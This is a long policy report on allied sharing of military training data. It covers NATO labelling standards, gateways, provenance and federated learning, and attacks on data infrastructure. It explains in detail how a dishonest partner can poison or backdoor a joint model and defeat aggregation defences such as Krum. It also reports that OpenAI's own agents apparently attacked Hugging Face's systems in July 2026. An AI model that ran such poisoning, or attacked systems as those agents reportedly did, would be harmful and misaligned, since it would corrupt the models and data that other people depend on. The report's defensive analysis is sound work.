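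STANAG 4774, a NATO standard, sets the format of confidentiality labels. Each label names the security policy it follows, a classification under that policy, and categories such as the countries that may receive the data. Software compares the label with the user's attributes and opens the picture only if

c_u ≥ c_d, R_d ⊆ R_u and P_d ∩ P_u ≠ ∅

Here c_u is the user's clearance and c_d is the picture's classification. R_d is the set of restrictions the user must satisfy in full, such as membership of a particular programme, and R_u is the set the user satisfies. P_d is the set of countries that may receive the picture, and P_u is the user's nationality. Suppose the navy labels a picture Secret, limits it to a maritime programme and allows its release to the agency's country. An agency analyst with Top Secret clearance still can't open it if she isn't in the programme.

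Isode (2023), a company that sells labelling software, explains that each network needs a policy file that sets out how to match labels with clearances and how to translate foreign labels into local ones. If NATO's 32 members translated directly between their national policies, they would need 992 translations, one in each direction for every pair. Translating through a common NATO policy would take 64, but each label would then go through two translations, and either could lose a distinction.

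A label is useful only if it stays with the right picture. STANAG 4778 covers ways to bind the two, and NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) describes these bindings as having "various types and strengths". The label can be inside the image file, in a wrapper around it, or in a separate file that refers to it. If a digital signature covers both the label and the picture, software can detect a swapped label. With a weaker binding, someone could attach an "unclassified" label to a secret picture undetected.

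NATO's register lists this 2017 edition of STANAG 4778 as promulgated, or formally issued. NATO's list of standards for mission networks, which allies join for an operation, includes the first edition of STANAG 4774, also from 2017. NATO combines both standards with STANAG 5636, which sets out the metadata people use to search for data.

These standards do not yet bind every member at home. NATO (2026) made consistent labelling and tagging a principle for the whole alliance in its digital strategy of January 2026. The strategy is only advice for national governments until they join a shared network for a NATO-led operation or for political and military consultation, when it becomes mandatory. A navy that waited until then to start labelling might have a large unlabelled archive. At ten seconds each, labelling a million images would take about 2,800 hours, so the navy would probably give whole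 batches the same label. This is quicker but tends to restrict many harmless images along with the sensitive ones.

### Encrypting each file

A label works only if every computer that holds the picture applies the label's rules. The Zero Trust Data Format enforces those rules by encrypting the data. It is at the core of ACP 240, a standard from the communications board of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Virtru (2025), which sells the technology, announced in October that Five Eyes partners and other allies were adopting ACP 240.

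With this kind of protection, the navy's software encrypts the picture with a new key and attaches the access rules, and a key service controls access to the key. When an analyst at the agency tries to open the picture, her software sends the service proof of her identity and attributes. If these satisfy the rules, the service lets her software decrypt the picture. The navy can later tell the service to refuse further requests, but it can't take back a copy she has already decrypted.

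The analyst also has to reach the key service or get the key in advance, which may be difficult in the field. *Vector Symbolic Open Source Information Discovery* (2024) notes that defence partners often have to share data over poor or intermittent connections.

ACP 240 and NATO's standards were diverging until recently. Kille (2026), in *Convergence of NATO & CCEB DCS Standards*, reports that early in 2026 the Five Eyes board fully aligned its rules for basic labelling and access control with NATO's. In May the two groups met to plan the next level, which includes encryption. By mid-2026 the Five Eyes had an encrypted format, but they and NATO still had to specify how to manage keys across countries and how a key service should work between networks.

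Kille runs Isode and edits a NATO communications standard, so he is well informed but has products to sell. Virtru has a similar commercial interest, which makes its less flattering reports more credible. Its *Operation HIGHMAST Validates ACP 240* describes users who tried the new approach on Operation Highmast, Britain's 2025 carrier deployment to the Indo-Pacific. Their biggest frustration was having to keep using older network-based systems for parts of the mission.

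### An audit of the US programme

The Pentagon wants a single environment in which any approved partner can see and act on data from the others' command systems. DoD OIG found progress but also basic gaps. The Air Force was building SABRE, the planned network for sharing data up to the Secret level, without a clear definition of what its first usable version had to do. The department also had no standard for tagging data on partner networks, so an officer whose report could be released to some countries but not others had no department-wide rule on which tags would enforce that limit.

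While SABRE was in development, Central Command and Indo-Pacific Command were each building their own system to connect partner networks. Commanders judged the security of these systems by their own criteria because the department had no standard method. The department approved one in March 2025, during the evaluation, and planned to review it after six months. The inspector general left the recommendations on SABRE and tagging open until officials could show they had carried them out.

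Without common tags, the new systems might end up as separate as the old ones. The audit also found that data-centric sharing might not comply with existing rules on giving classified information to foreigners, a problem that finishing the software would not resolve.

### Tests with thousands of participants

NATO tests whether its members' systems work together at an annual exercise in Poland called CWIX. Its published figures have grown quickly.

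| Year | Participants | Systems or capabilities | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | More than 1,500 | No figure | More than 12,000 |
| 2025 | Nearly 3,000 | More than 570 | More than 25,000 |
| 2026 | More than 4,000 | More than 600 | More than 30,000 |

The organiser, NATO Allied Command Transformation, published the 2022 and 2025 figures in its report on the 2022 exercise and in *CWIX25 Delivers Digital Interoperability for NATO & Nations* (2025). The host, NATO Joint Force Training Centre, published the 2026 figures in *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026). Other counts for 2026 vary widely. Polskie Radio's *NATO's largest interoperability exercise wraps up in Poland with 40,000 system tests* (2026) gives more than 40,000 tests, while the Army of North Macedonia gives more than 25,000.

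The success rate matters more than the number of tests. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026) acknowledges that some problems appeared only when systems were connected to each other, but gives no pass rate or count of faults. One participant, the NATO headquarters NRDC-GR in Greece, reported successfully completing 595 of its 677 assigned tests, or 88 percent. The other 82 may have failed or not been run. NRDC-GR was testing the fifth version of NATO's mission network specifications, which includes STANAG 4774, but did not publish separate results for labels. Isode (2026) reports that several nations tried out the label standards together at the 2025 exercise.

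These tests can show that a picture and its label reach another country's system in usable form. A picture with a false training label would presumably pass as easily as one with a correct training label. The organisers could check this by planting records they know are false and counting how many the recipients notice.

### What a gateway checks

Suppose the navy wants to send a picture of a frigate from its secret network to the agency's training set. An officer attaches a confidentiality label that allows the release, and the navy signs the picture and label together. The picture must then pass through a cross-domain gateway, a controlled device that checks data before it moves between networks of different classification or ownership. The navy mainly wants to stop secrets from leaving, while the agency mainly wants to keep malicious software out.

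The table shows how typical gateway checks would handle one of the photographs the broker doctored before selling them to the navy.

| Check | What it is meant to stop | Result for the doctored photograph |
|---|---|---|
| File format | A malformed file that could attack the software opening it | Passes, because it is an ordinary image file |
| Malware scan | Known malicious code | Passes, because only the picture is false |
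| Confidentiality label | Release to a country that may not have the picture | Passes, because the navy labelled it correctly |
| Signature | A change since the navy signed it | Passes, because the broker changed it earlier |
| Human review | Sensitive details that the label missed | Probably passes, because the reviewer is looking for secrets |

A gateway could also scan for signs of poisoning, but only in one image or batch at a time. A backdoor may become apparent only when someone trains a model on the pooled images.

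Gateways can also interfere with other protections. Some rebuild every image to remove anything hidden in the file, which may erase a very faint trigger but also breaks the navy's signature. The gateway would have to check the old signature before signing the new file, and the agency would have to trust the gateway as well as the navy. Gateways also can't inspect an encrypted image without decrypting it, so the navy would have to give the gateway access to the key or let the agency inspect the image after decrypting it.

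If the picture passes, the agency's software translates the navy's label into local terms and checks whether the training system may use the picture. The system then decrypts the picture and adds it to the million others, so the encryption no longer protects that copy.

The finished dataset needs a label too. A cautious rule would give it the highest classification of any picture in it and allow its release only to countries that may see every picture. If 999,900 pictures were releasable to three countries and the other 100 to only two of them, the third country could not receive the dataset. The trained model also needs a label, because it is a new file that does not inherit one automatically and may reveal something about the pictures used to train it. Leaving out those 100 pictures before training would probably reduce accuracy only slightly and avoid a dispute over release.

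### When the source is secret

A picture's provenance can be more sensitive than the picture. The flight number and time might reveal where the navy's aircraft patrol, and the broker's name might expose a supplier the navy wants to protect. The navy may remove these details before sending the picture. The agency would then receive a picture with a valid signature and a correct confidentiality label, but no record of who took it.

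This makes poisoned data much harder to find. Suppose the broker doctored 300 of his 20,000 photographs, or 1.5 percent. If the agency knows which photographs are his and examines 200 of them at random, it has a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.985²⁰⁰) of finding at least one doctored picture. If it doesn't know and picks 200 at random from the whole million, the chance is about 6 percent. It would have to examine about 10,000 for a 95 percent chance. These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every doctored photograph they examine.

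The navy could solve much of this problem without naming the broker. It could attach the same code, such as "source 14", to every photograph he supplied, which would let the agency sample his pictures separately and remove them all if any turned out to be false. The navy could also send a hash of the full provenance record. If a dispute arose, a cleared inspector could use the hash to check that the navy had not rewritten the record after sending it.

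When allies keep their sources secret, one source can also look like several. If two allies bought the same doctored photographs and neither named the broker, the agency might treat the two sets as independent evidence. Comparing file hashes would reveal the duplication only if the copies were identical.

### NATO's plans for shared data and its quality

NATO's digital programme documents describe cooperation on sharing training data as vital to its AI ambitions (NATO). They provide for an Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem, through which governments, companies and researchers will share and use data. NATO planned to start with unclassified data on selected subjects, possibly including maritime data. In that first phase, the system could therefore suit commercial images of ships but not classified naval ones. NATO planned a first working version by the second quarter of 2025, but its digital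 strategy of January 2026 does not report whether it met that date.

NATO's member governments approved the Data Strategy for the Alliance in February 2025. It sets a 2030 target for using the ecosystem to exploit "curated, quality data". One of its principles is that users should be able to assess the integrity of data and of the systems that handle it. The strategy also lets data suppliers set the rules for access, which could leave users without the information they need to make that assessment.

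NATO published a Data Quality Framework in August 2025, partly to help members prepare data to train AI (NATO, 2025). It has seven dimensions: accuracy, completeness, consistency, uniqueness, timeliness, validity and granularity. Members are to choose measurable indicators for each dimension that suit the type of data and its use, and record the results in metadata with the data's provenance and lineage. If the navy did this thoroughly, the agency would learn far more about the data than from a confidentiality label.

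Integrity is not one of the seven dimensions, although it is one of the nine that the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence uses. A doctored photograph could be complete, unique, recent, detailed and in the right format, and it could agree with every other record of the ship if the broker's story were consistent. It would clearly fail only on accuracy, which can't be measured without independent knowledge of what the ship was. The supplier may also assess the data itself, and the navy would give the broker's photographs good scores if it believed him.

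Allies expect such attacks. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, lists poisoned training data among the ways an adversary could attack the alliance's AI.

NATO's intelligence officers can already pass on doubts about a source without naming it. They grade the source's reliability from A to F and the credibility of the information from 1 to 6. The Data Quality Framework has no such grade for suppliers of training data, but a navy could attach one to the code that stands for each source. A broker whose photographers nobody had vetted would get an F, which means his reliability cannot be judged, and the agency would know to examine his pictures first.

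## Training a joint model without pooling the data

The ally's navy could help train the ship identifier without sending the agencies any pictures. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together by exchanging updates to it, while each keeps its own data. The navy's pictures never pass through a gateway, and the navy need not reveal who took them. But the agencies lose the chance to examine the broker's photographs, because they see the navy's contribution only as a long list of numbers.

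### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) presents the method, which was developed at Google for phones because their owners' photos and messages are often too private to collect in one place. In the ship project, one agency would run a central server and send every partner the same starting model. Each partner would train the model for a while on its own images and send back the updated weights. The server would average these weights to produce the starting model for the next round. The partners would repeat this until the model stopped improving.

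The average gives more influence to partners with more images:

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₜ₊₁ᵏ

Here wₜ₊₁ᵏ is the set of weights that partner k sends back, nₖ is the number of images it has, and n is the total for all partners.

Averaging works better when participants start from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits and averaged their weights. The averaged model did better than either of the two when both had started from the same random weights, but did badly when they had started from different ones. They also found that training for longer between exchanges cut the number of exchanges needed by a factor of 10 to 100. That would help allies, because every exchange has to cross between separate secret networks.

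Training without pooling the data does not keep the data entirely secret. In a simple model that counts words, an update can reveal exactly which words a phone's owner typed. Updates to an image model are harder to read, but McMahan and colleagues say attacks on them are still possible.

### How one false update moves the average

Suppose the first agency has 400,000 images, and the second agency and the navy have 300,000 each. For one of the model's millions of weights, the first agency sends back 0.60, the second sends 0.70, and the navy sends 0.50. The new value is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.60.

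Suppose an intruder controls the navy's training computer and wants this weight to be zero. He sends −1.5, and the average becomes 0.24 + 0.21 − 0.45 = 0. In general, he sends (U − S)/λ, where U is the value he wants, S is the other partners' combined contribution and λ is his own share of the average. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single dishonest participant can do this to any weighted average.

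The intruder can treat every weight the same way and so replace the joint model with his own, which contains the backdoor. To hit his target exactly, he has to know what the others sent, but he could probably estimate this well from their updates in the previous round. He can also raise the navy's share of the average from 30 to 50 percent by falsely claiming 700,000 images instead of 300,000.

### The median and Krum

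A robust aggregation rule combines the updates so that a few false ones have limited effect. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. With 0.60, 0.70 and the intruder's −1.5, it gives 0.60. As long as fewer than half of the partners are dishonest, the median lies between values that honest partners sent.

The median of the participants' proposed changes can still move a weight in the wrong direction. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest participants propose changing a weight by −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two dishonest participants propose −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, so the weight falls when it should rise.

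Krum, the rule Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. The partners first decide how many dishonest participants, f, they want to withstand. For each of the n updates, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances to them. It then uses only the update with the lowest total.

With five partners and f = 1, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. If the partners send 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.70 and −1.5 for a model with a single weight, 0.62 is selected because it has the lowest score, 0.02² + 0.03² = 0.0013. The false value, −1.5, scores about 8.9.

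Krum ignores distant updates because two dishonest partners could otherwise work together to control which update the server chooses. One would send an extreme update to pull the centre of all the updates towards it. The other would send that centre as its own update, and the server would choose it because the centre always has the smallest total distance to all the updates.

The guarantee requires n > 2f + 2. Up to f of an update's n − f − 2 neighbours may be dishonest, and the condition ensures that at least one is honest, so the server can't choose a false update based only on its closeness to other false ones. A group of three, such as the AUKUS security partnership (Australia, Britain and the United States), therefore can't tolerate any dishonest members. If the three set f to 1 anyway, each update has 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbours, every total is zero and the server has no basis for choosing.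 The Five Eyes could tolerate one dishonest member, and NATO's 32 members could tolerate 14.

The NATO figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the proof has a second condition. It concerns the gradient, the change to the weights that the honest partners' updates are estimating. The typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be less than 1/η of the gradient's length, where

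η = √(2(n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)))

| Partners | Dishonest partners to withstand | Largest typical error in an honest update |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 41 percent of the gradient's length |
| 5 | 1 | 24 percent |
| 32 | 1 | 12 percent |
| 32 | 14 | 1.7 percent |

To withstand 14 dishonest members, the 18 honest ones would have to send almost identical updates. Partners can reduce random error by computing each update from more images, but this does not help if their images differ systematically.

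### The ally with the rarest data

The proof also assumes that honest partners draw their data at random from the same source, but allies usually want to train together because their data differs. Suppose only the navy has pictures of icebreakers. Training on them raises one weight from 0 to 0.8, while the agencies' training leaves it at 0. The weighted average is 0.24, so the joint model starts to learn about icebreakers. The median is 0, so the joint model learns nothing about them from that weight. In a larger group, Krum would probably never choose the navy's update, because it would be the furthest from the others.

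*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of different rules on the CIFAR-10 photographs, divided unevenly among 1,000 participants. Plain averaging reached 86.6 percent, Multi-Krum 86.2 percent, the median 84.2 percent and Krum only 46.9 percent. Multi-Krum selects several updates in turn and averages them, but it cannot do this with only five partners and still guarantee that it will withstand one dishonest member.

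Norm-bounding may suit a small alliance better. It shrinks any update longer than an agreed limit and then averages the updates as usual. The navy's icebreaker update would still count, though possibly for less. An intruder could push the model in the wrong direction, but only by a limited amount each round. In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, a model trained with norm-bounding was as accurate as one trained with plain averaging.

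No one can reliably tell an honest partner with unusual data from a dishonest one by analysing the updates alone. If the navy's update kept standing out, the agencies could ask the navy for a few dozen releasable icebreaker pictures and test whether its version of the model recognised them better. If it did, that would support the navy's explanation, although a backdoored model could also pass the test.

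### Hiding updates or inspecting them

Updates can reveal data, so the navy may not want to show its update to the agency that runs the server. Secure aggregation hides each update behind random numbers that cancel out in the total. In the earlier example, the partners' weighted contributions were 0.24, 0.21 and 0.15. Suppose the two agencies agree on the number 7, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The first agency also adds 2 and the second adds 5, and the navy subtracts both. The server receives 9.24, −1.79 and −6.85, which total 0.60. Real systems use far larger random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so a single masked value reveals nothing.

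This protection also hides false updates. If the intruder sent −1.5 for the navy, the server would receive −7.45 from the navy, which looks no more suspicious than −6.85. The server can't use the median, which requires the separate values, or Krum, which requires the distances between them.

If the partners trusted the chip's maker, they could run the aggregation in a secure enclave, which would examine each update and release only the result. Alternatively, each partner could provide a cryptographic proof that its update's norm is within the agreed limit. This makes norm-bounding possible without revealing the update, but requires extra computation.

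With only three partners, secure aggregation hides less than it would among thousands of phones. Each partner can subtract its own contribution from the total to learn the sum of the other two, and any two partners who cooperate can calculate the third's contribution exactly. Since a single false update can also do a lot of damage in a small group, the ship partners would probably gain more from inspecting individual updates than from keeping them secret.

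The server can test each update on reference pictures and reject any that lowers accuracy, but this would miss a backdoor. If the navy unknowingly trained on the 300 photographs the broker doctored, its update would probably look much like one from clean data. The agencies could ask the navy to check a sample of the broker's pictures, but they would have to trust the result it reported.

### Why experiments disagree about the danger

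Researchers disagree about how easily a participant can poison a federated model, partly because they assume different numbers of participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, studied systems with thousands of phones or more. They argue that an attacker could realistically corrupt the data on at most 0.1 percent of the phones, or break into about 0.01 percent and alter the updates themselves. Earlier research had assumed 20 to 50 percent. For Google's keyboard app, which had about a billion installations, 25 percent would be 250 million phones.

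Under the lower assumptions, even plain averaging remained fairly accurate. On CIFAR-10, corrupted data reduced accuracy from 86.6 to 85.1 percent, and altered updates reduced it to 82.9. On a set of shopping records, corrupted data had almost no effect, but altered updates reduced accuracy from 85.4 to 76.4 percent. For a third dataset, of handwritten characters, the paper's introduction reports a loss of 10 percentage points from altered updates, but its results section reports a loss of about 2. With robust rules, attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1 percent of the phones were compromised.

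Plain averaging survived mainly because the server picked only 25 to 50 of the thousands of phones for each round, so many rounds included no attacker. In an alliance, every partner takes part in every round, and one dishonest member is 33 percent of a group of three or 20 percent of a group of five. The assumptions that Shejwalkar and colleagues reject as unrealistic for phones are therefore about right for allies.

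They also consider federations of up to 100 organisations, such as banks and hospitals, and test one with 50. They report that data poisoning by an organisation's customers is completely ineffective in that test, even against plain averaging. The broker's position is similar to those customers', because his photographs reach the joint model only after the navy has mixed them with its own. But the attacks tested were meant to lower the model's overall accuracy, not to plant a backdoor. The success of a backdoor attack depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

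Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test altered updates from organisations. They argue that such an attack is impractical because it would require an attacker to stay inside a professionally maintained network for a long time, or a member to break its contract. This argument may be reasonable for banks, but it is weak for governments because foreign intelligence services do break into government networks and stay there. Russian intelligence spent months inside US agencies' networks in 2020 after compromising SolarWinds software.

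Other researchers have designed stronger attacks. *Fall of Empires* proves that Krum can fail when there are as many dishonest participants as its condition allows. The dishonest participants all send the same false update, which is the average of the honest updates, scaled and with its sign reversed. If the honest updates are widely scattered around a small average, the false update is closer to the centre than most of them. Krum then chooses it, and the model moves in the wrong direction. The proof assumes that the attacker can see every honest update and that there are many honest participants, so it does not apply to a group of five. It is consistent with Krum's original guarantee, which holds only if honest updates agree closely.

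*BadSampler* (2024) criticises much of the earlier work for unrealistic assumptions, as Shejwalkar and colleagues do, but reaches a different conclusion. Its attack stays within the ranges they consider practical and is designed to defeat robust aggregation rules. It exploits catastrophic forgetting, a model's tendency to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on something else.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether federated learning can be backdoored. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences for federated learning, cites one paper titled "Can you really backdoor federated learning?" and another whose title includes "Yes, you really can".

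The 2025 and 2026 experiments suggest that allies should take backdoors seriously. Some backdoors needed fewer than a hundred poisoned examples. Clean data strengthened others, so the agencies' clean pictures might strengthen a backdoor from the navy's data. But those experiments did not use federated learning, where averaging might weaken a backdoor that comes from only one partner's data.

### What the AUKUS trials published

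AUKUS held its first trial of AI and autonomy in April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield in southern England. According to Security & Defence PLUS's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023), which reproduces a British government announcement, a swarm of drones from the three countries detected and tracked military targets in real time. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) lists two world firsts: the partners exchanged AI models and used them on each other's drones, and they retrained models while the drones were flying. Janes (2023) reported that the teams had developed the models jointly and changed them in flight to recognise new targets.

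Exchanging finished models is simpler than federated learning, and the Australian announcement does not mention averaging updates. Like a buyer, a country that receives an ally's model can check the signature and test the model but cannot see the training data.

Retraining in flight makes these checks harder. The signature on the tested version does not cover the retrained one. Live pictures also become training data within minutes, so an opponent who placed decoys under the drones might influence the next version. The partners could allow retraining only on pictures that a person had labelled, but that would slow the retraining down.

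A later trial took place at Project Convergence, an annual US-hosted exercise. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, published in August 2024, reports that several drones from each country shared the same airspace and helped a human operator locate, disable and destroy ground targets. A joint AUKUS team retrained the AI and loaded it onto the drones. The announcement calls the data exchange seamless and refers to significant improvements since 2023, but gives no figures for either.

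The Australian and British announcements show that the three countries can run each other's models on their own aircraft. They do not report the models' accuracy before and after retraining, how many new pictures the retraining took, or how often the models mistook something else for a target. They also do not mention any attempt to get the partners to accept a poisoned update or model. The organisers could secretly ask one country to supply a backdoored model and record whether the other two noticed.

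AUKUS has since moved to larger exercises at sea. The Vanguard USA's *AUKUS partners test 40-plus autonomous, crewed systems* describes an exercise off California, scheduled for 5 to 25 October 2026, with more than 40 technologies. The US Navy has not identified them or said when it will share results. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* focuses on sensors for underwater vehicles, which the three fleets are to share from 2027. Both emphasise connecting the countries' systems rather than training models together.

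### Training inside the owner's system

In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced a platform on which partners can train models on the country's battlefield data without receiving the sensitive data itself, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Britain became the first foreign country to get access, under an agreement signed on 24 August. The data includes pictures of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors. Up to 12 British defence companies will be able to use it, according to *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026).

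This avoids the problems of averaging, because no partner sends updates that could corrupt a shared model. It also lets Ukraine record which company trained on which pictures. But each company depends on one supplier for accurate data, and 12 companies that train on the same wrong labels may all produce models with the same fault.

Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on the data help identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. That figure does not measure how many labels are wrong or how often the systems mistake something harmless for a target. A company could estimate the share of wrong labels itself if the platform let its staff view the pictures. If they checked 300 pictures at random and found no wrong labels, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the labels were wrong.

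## Data and data centres as targets in conflict

Ukraine's platform keeps its battlefield pictures under one owner's control, which may also give Russia a single place to attack. A missile strike on the servers would stop the British companies from training their models, and the damage would be obvious. If an intruder instead relabelled some pictures of tanks as trucks, the companies would go on training with false data. The publicly known attacks on data infrastructure in 2025 and 2026 mostly cut off access or exposed data. Military analysts are now also debating whether and how to corrupt an enemy's data.

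### What governments count as critical

Data that travels between continents usually goes through undersea cables. TechSpot reports that these cables carry 99 percent of global internet traffic, but this must mean traffic between continents, since data sent within a city has no sea to cross. Small Wars Journal (2026) divides a cable's route into a "wet" part, which comes ashore at a manhole on the beach, and a "dry" part, which runs through a landing station to data centres. An attacker can cut the cable in either part.

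Many agencies rent storage and computing from cloud companies instead of running their own data centres. TRENDS's *Has Iran Exposed Everything?* warns against relying heavily on a few large providers and notes that a physical attack bypasses cyber defences. According to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), over half of US agencies are adopting AI agents, which makes the data centres that run them more attractive targets.

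Some data is also infrastructure. Other systems check their facts against reference datasets, such as population or shipping registers, and public repositories such as Hugging Face supply models and datasets to developers around the world. ARI, a US advocacy group, counts outside infrastructure as part of the AI sector if it is purpose-built for AI computing or becomes an inherent part of it. Its examples include power plants on the sites of AI data centres and the communication links between those centres. A dataset used to train hundreds of models seems just as essential, but governments have mostly designated buildings and services as critical infrastructure.

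The European Union's NIS2 Directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law, requires data centre and cloud companies to manage their security risks and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. They must then send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Australia has treated data storage and processing as a critical sector since 2021, and owners of critical assets there must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours.

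Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation gave operators more government support in an emergency but no new legal duties. Ministers introduced a bill in November 2025 to add such duties. The US list of 16 critical sectors, which predates the current administration, includes information technology and communications but has no separate entry for data centres.

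The European definition of an incident includes damage to the integrity of data, so a cloud company may have to report altered records as well as a power failure. But it can report only the alterations it notices. The duty also does not cover poisoning at the source. If a stranger uploads doctored ship photographs to a repository in the ordinary way, the host has no incident to report because nobody has broken into its systems.

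### Attacks on data centres and databases

During the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian drones attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, according to FeedBagel's *Data Centers as Strategic Military Targets*, a summary of a Fortune article. RealClearWorld's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* (2026) describes attacks on data centres as a major change in warfare, though Microsoft had already reported that Russia targeted a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile in 2022. Russia and Ukraine have both attacked data centres in their war, and *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines four major legal questions that these attacks raise.

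Under the law of armed conflict, a building is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. A commercial data centre that runs an army's software may meet this test even if it also stores hospital records, although the attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians. A government could lower that risk by keeping military and hospital data in separate buildings.

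Drones and missiles can only destroy a copy of the data or cut people off from it. Intruders can change the data itself, for example by replacing the label "frigate" with "trawler", and it is often hard to tell afterwards whether they did. In November 2026 a security breach at the US Agriculture Department affected mapping, contracts and payments to farmers, and officials shut systems down. In the same week, news organisations reported an apparent intrusion into the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police use to look up fugitives, missing people and stolen property.

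Eastman (2026) suggests in *Is This World War III, Fought In Code?* that such incidents may be the opening phase of a world war. The news reports she quotes do not identify an attacker in either case or mention altered records. Whether records were copied or changed matters particularly for the FBI database, because an intruder who copied them would have learned whom the police are looking for, while one who changed them could get the wrong person arrested.

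OpenAI has said its own agents probably carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face's systems. While still investigating the attack, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models or datasets, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). It made a stronger claim about the software it distributes, saying it had "verified clean" its container images and published packages. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports the same two findings.

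Finding no evidence of tampering gives less assurance than checking every file. A developer who needs certainty about one model could compare its hash with that of a copy downloaded before the weekend of 11 July, when the attack took place.

### Returning to a known-good version

A government can recover more easily from losing access to data if it has a copy somewhere else. A fire at a South Korean government data centre in September 2025 destroyed about 858 terabytes of officials' files because the storage system had no backup at another site. A 2021 fire at the French company OVHcloud took about 3.6 million websites offline, according to War on the Rocks. At least one copy should be offline, since an intruder who controls the main database may be able to delete any backup connected to it.

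Estonia keeps copies of its most important registers in what it calls a data embassy in Luxembourg, under an agreement the two countries signed in 2017. The servers are in a Luxembourg government data centre, but Estonia controls them, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises or search the data without Estonia's permission. If an invader seized or destroyed the country's own data centres, the Estonian government could still use its registers.

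*Gathering Clouds* (Herzinger, 2026) applies to computing the military idea of strategic depth, which usually means the distance an enemy has to cross to reach a country's vital centres. Estonia has little of it on its own territory. Its agreement to keep copies of its data in Luxembourg can't stop a missile, but an attacker would have to strike a second NATO member to destroy those copies.

A data embassy gives less protection against corruption. If its copies update automatically, a false record entered in Tallinn soon reaches Luxembourg. Suppose an intruder changes 200 entries in a shipping register on 1 March, and the agency discovers this 101 days later. If it has kept only the last 30 nightly copies, all of them contain the false entries. If it had also kept one copy from each month for a year, it would have needed only 12 more copies and could go back to the one from the end of February.

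The agency would then have to re-enter the genuine changes made since February, checking each against its source, and withdraw or retrain any model trained on the false entries. The February copy is a known-good version only if the agency can show that it predates the intrusion. If investigators can't date the intrusion, they have to compare older and older copies with records the intruder could not have reached, such as paper certificates or another country's register.

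### Corrupting a decision support system

A decision support system gathers and analyses data to give officials or commanders assessments and recommendations. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe one that combines intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list of targets. An adversary could poison such a system's training data, feed the system false inputs such as spoofed sensor readings, or plant a backdoor that makes it, for example, target allied forces. Researchers have observed these failures in experiments, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue only that they could plausibly occur in military operations.

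Of the three sources in their example, social media is probably the easiest to corrupt. In 2019 NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, paid €300 for about 54,000 fake comments, likes, views and followers. About four in five were still online four weeks later. The experiment suggests that false signals are cheap to create, but it is old and tested the platforms' defences, so it does not show that a military system would have treated the fake accounts as real.

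In *The Data Is the Target* (Lawfare, 19 November 2026), Bresnick and Probasco explain why armies use such sources anyway. Decision support systems generally work better with more data, which encourages armies to combine their own intelligence with commercial and public information. This also exposes them to forged documents and synthetic pictures, which AI makes cheaper to produce. Bresnick and Probasco cite the false report about the Chinese ship as an example of the risk, although nobody has reported that an adversary planted anything in that case.

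Corrupted data would be harder to notice when an AI system produces a plan than when it identifies an object. Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data* that if a classifier reports a tank, soldiers can look at the sensor data themselves. They cannot check a plan of attack in this way, because nobody knows in advance whether it will work. Even if the plan fails, it may still have been the best one available. An enemy who corrupted the data behind it could therefore remain undetected, because the staff would have several innocent explanations for the failure.

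### What scenarios can show

Kunertova studied how adversaries might attack NATO's AI over the next decade. She drew on published documents, expert interviews and a closed workshop in Washington, and then developed three scenarios to compare with a baseline.

In "guarded opportunism", disciplined cybersecurity and reliable power supplies keep the risks manageable. In "brave new world", which she considers less likely but more dangerous, an adversary uses the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons to disable electronics. In "minority report", leaders overestimate what AI can do in the near term and race for advantages that don't exist.

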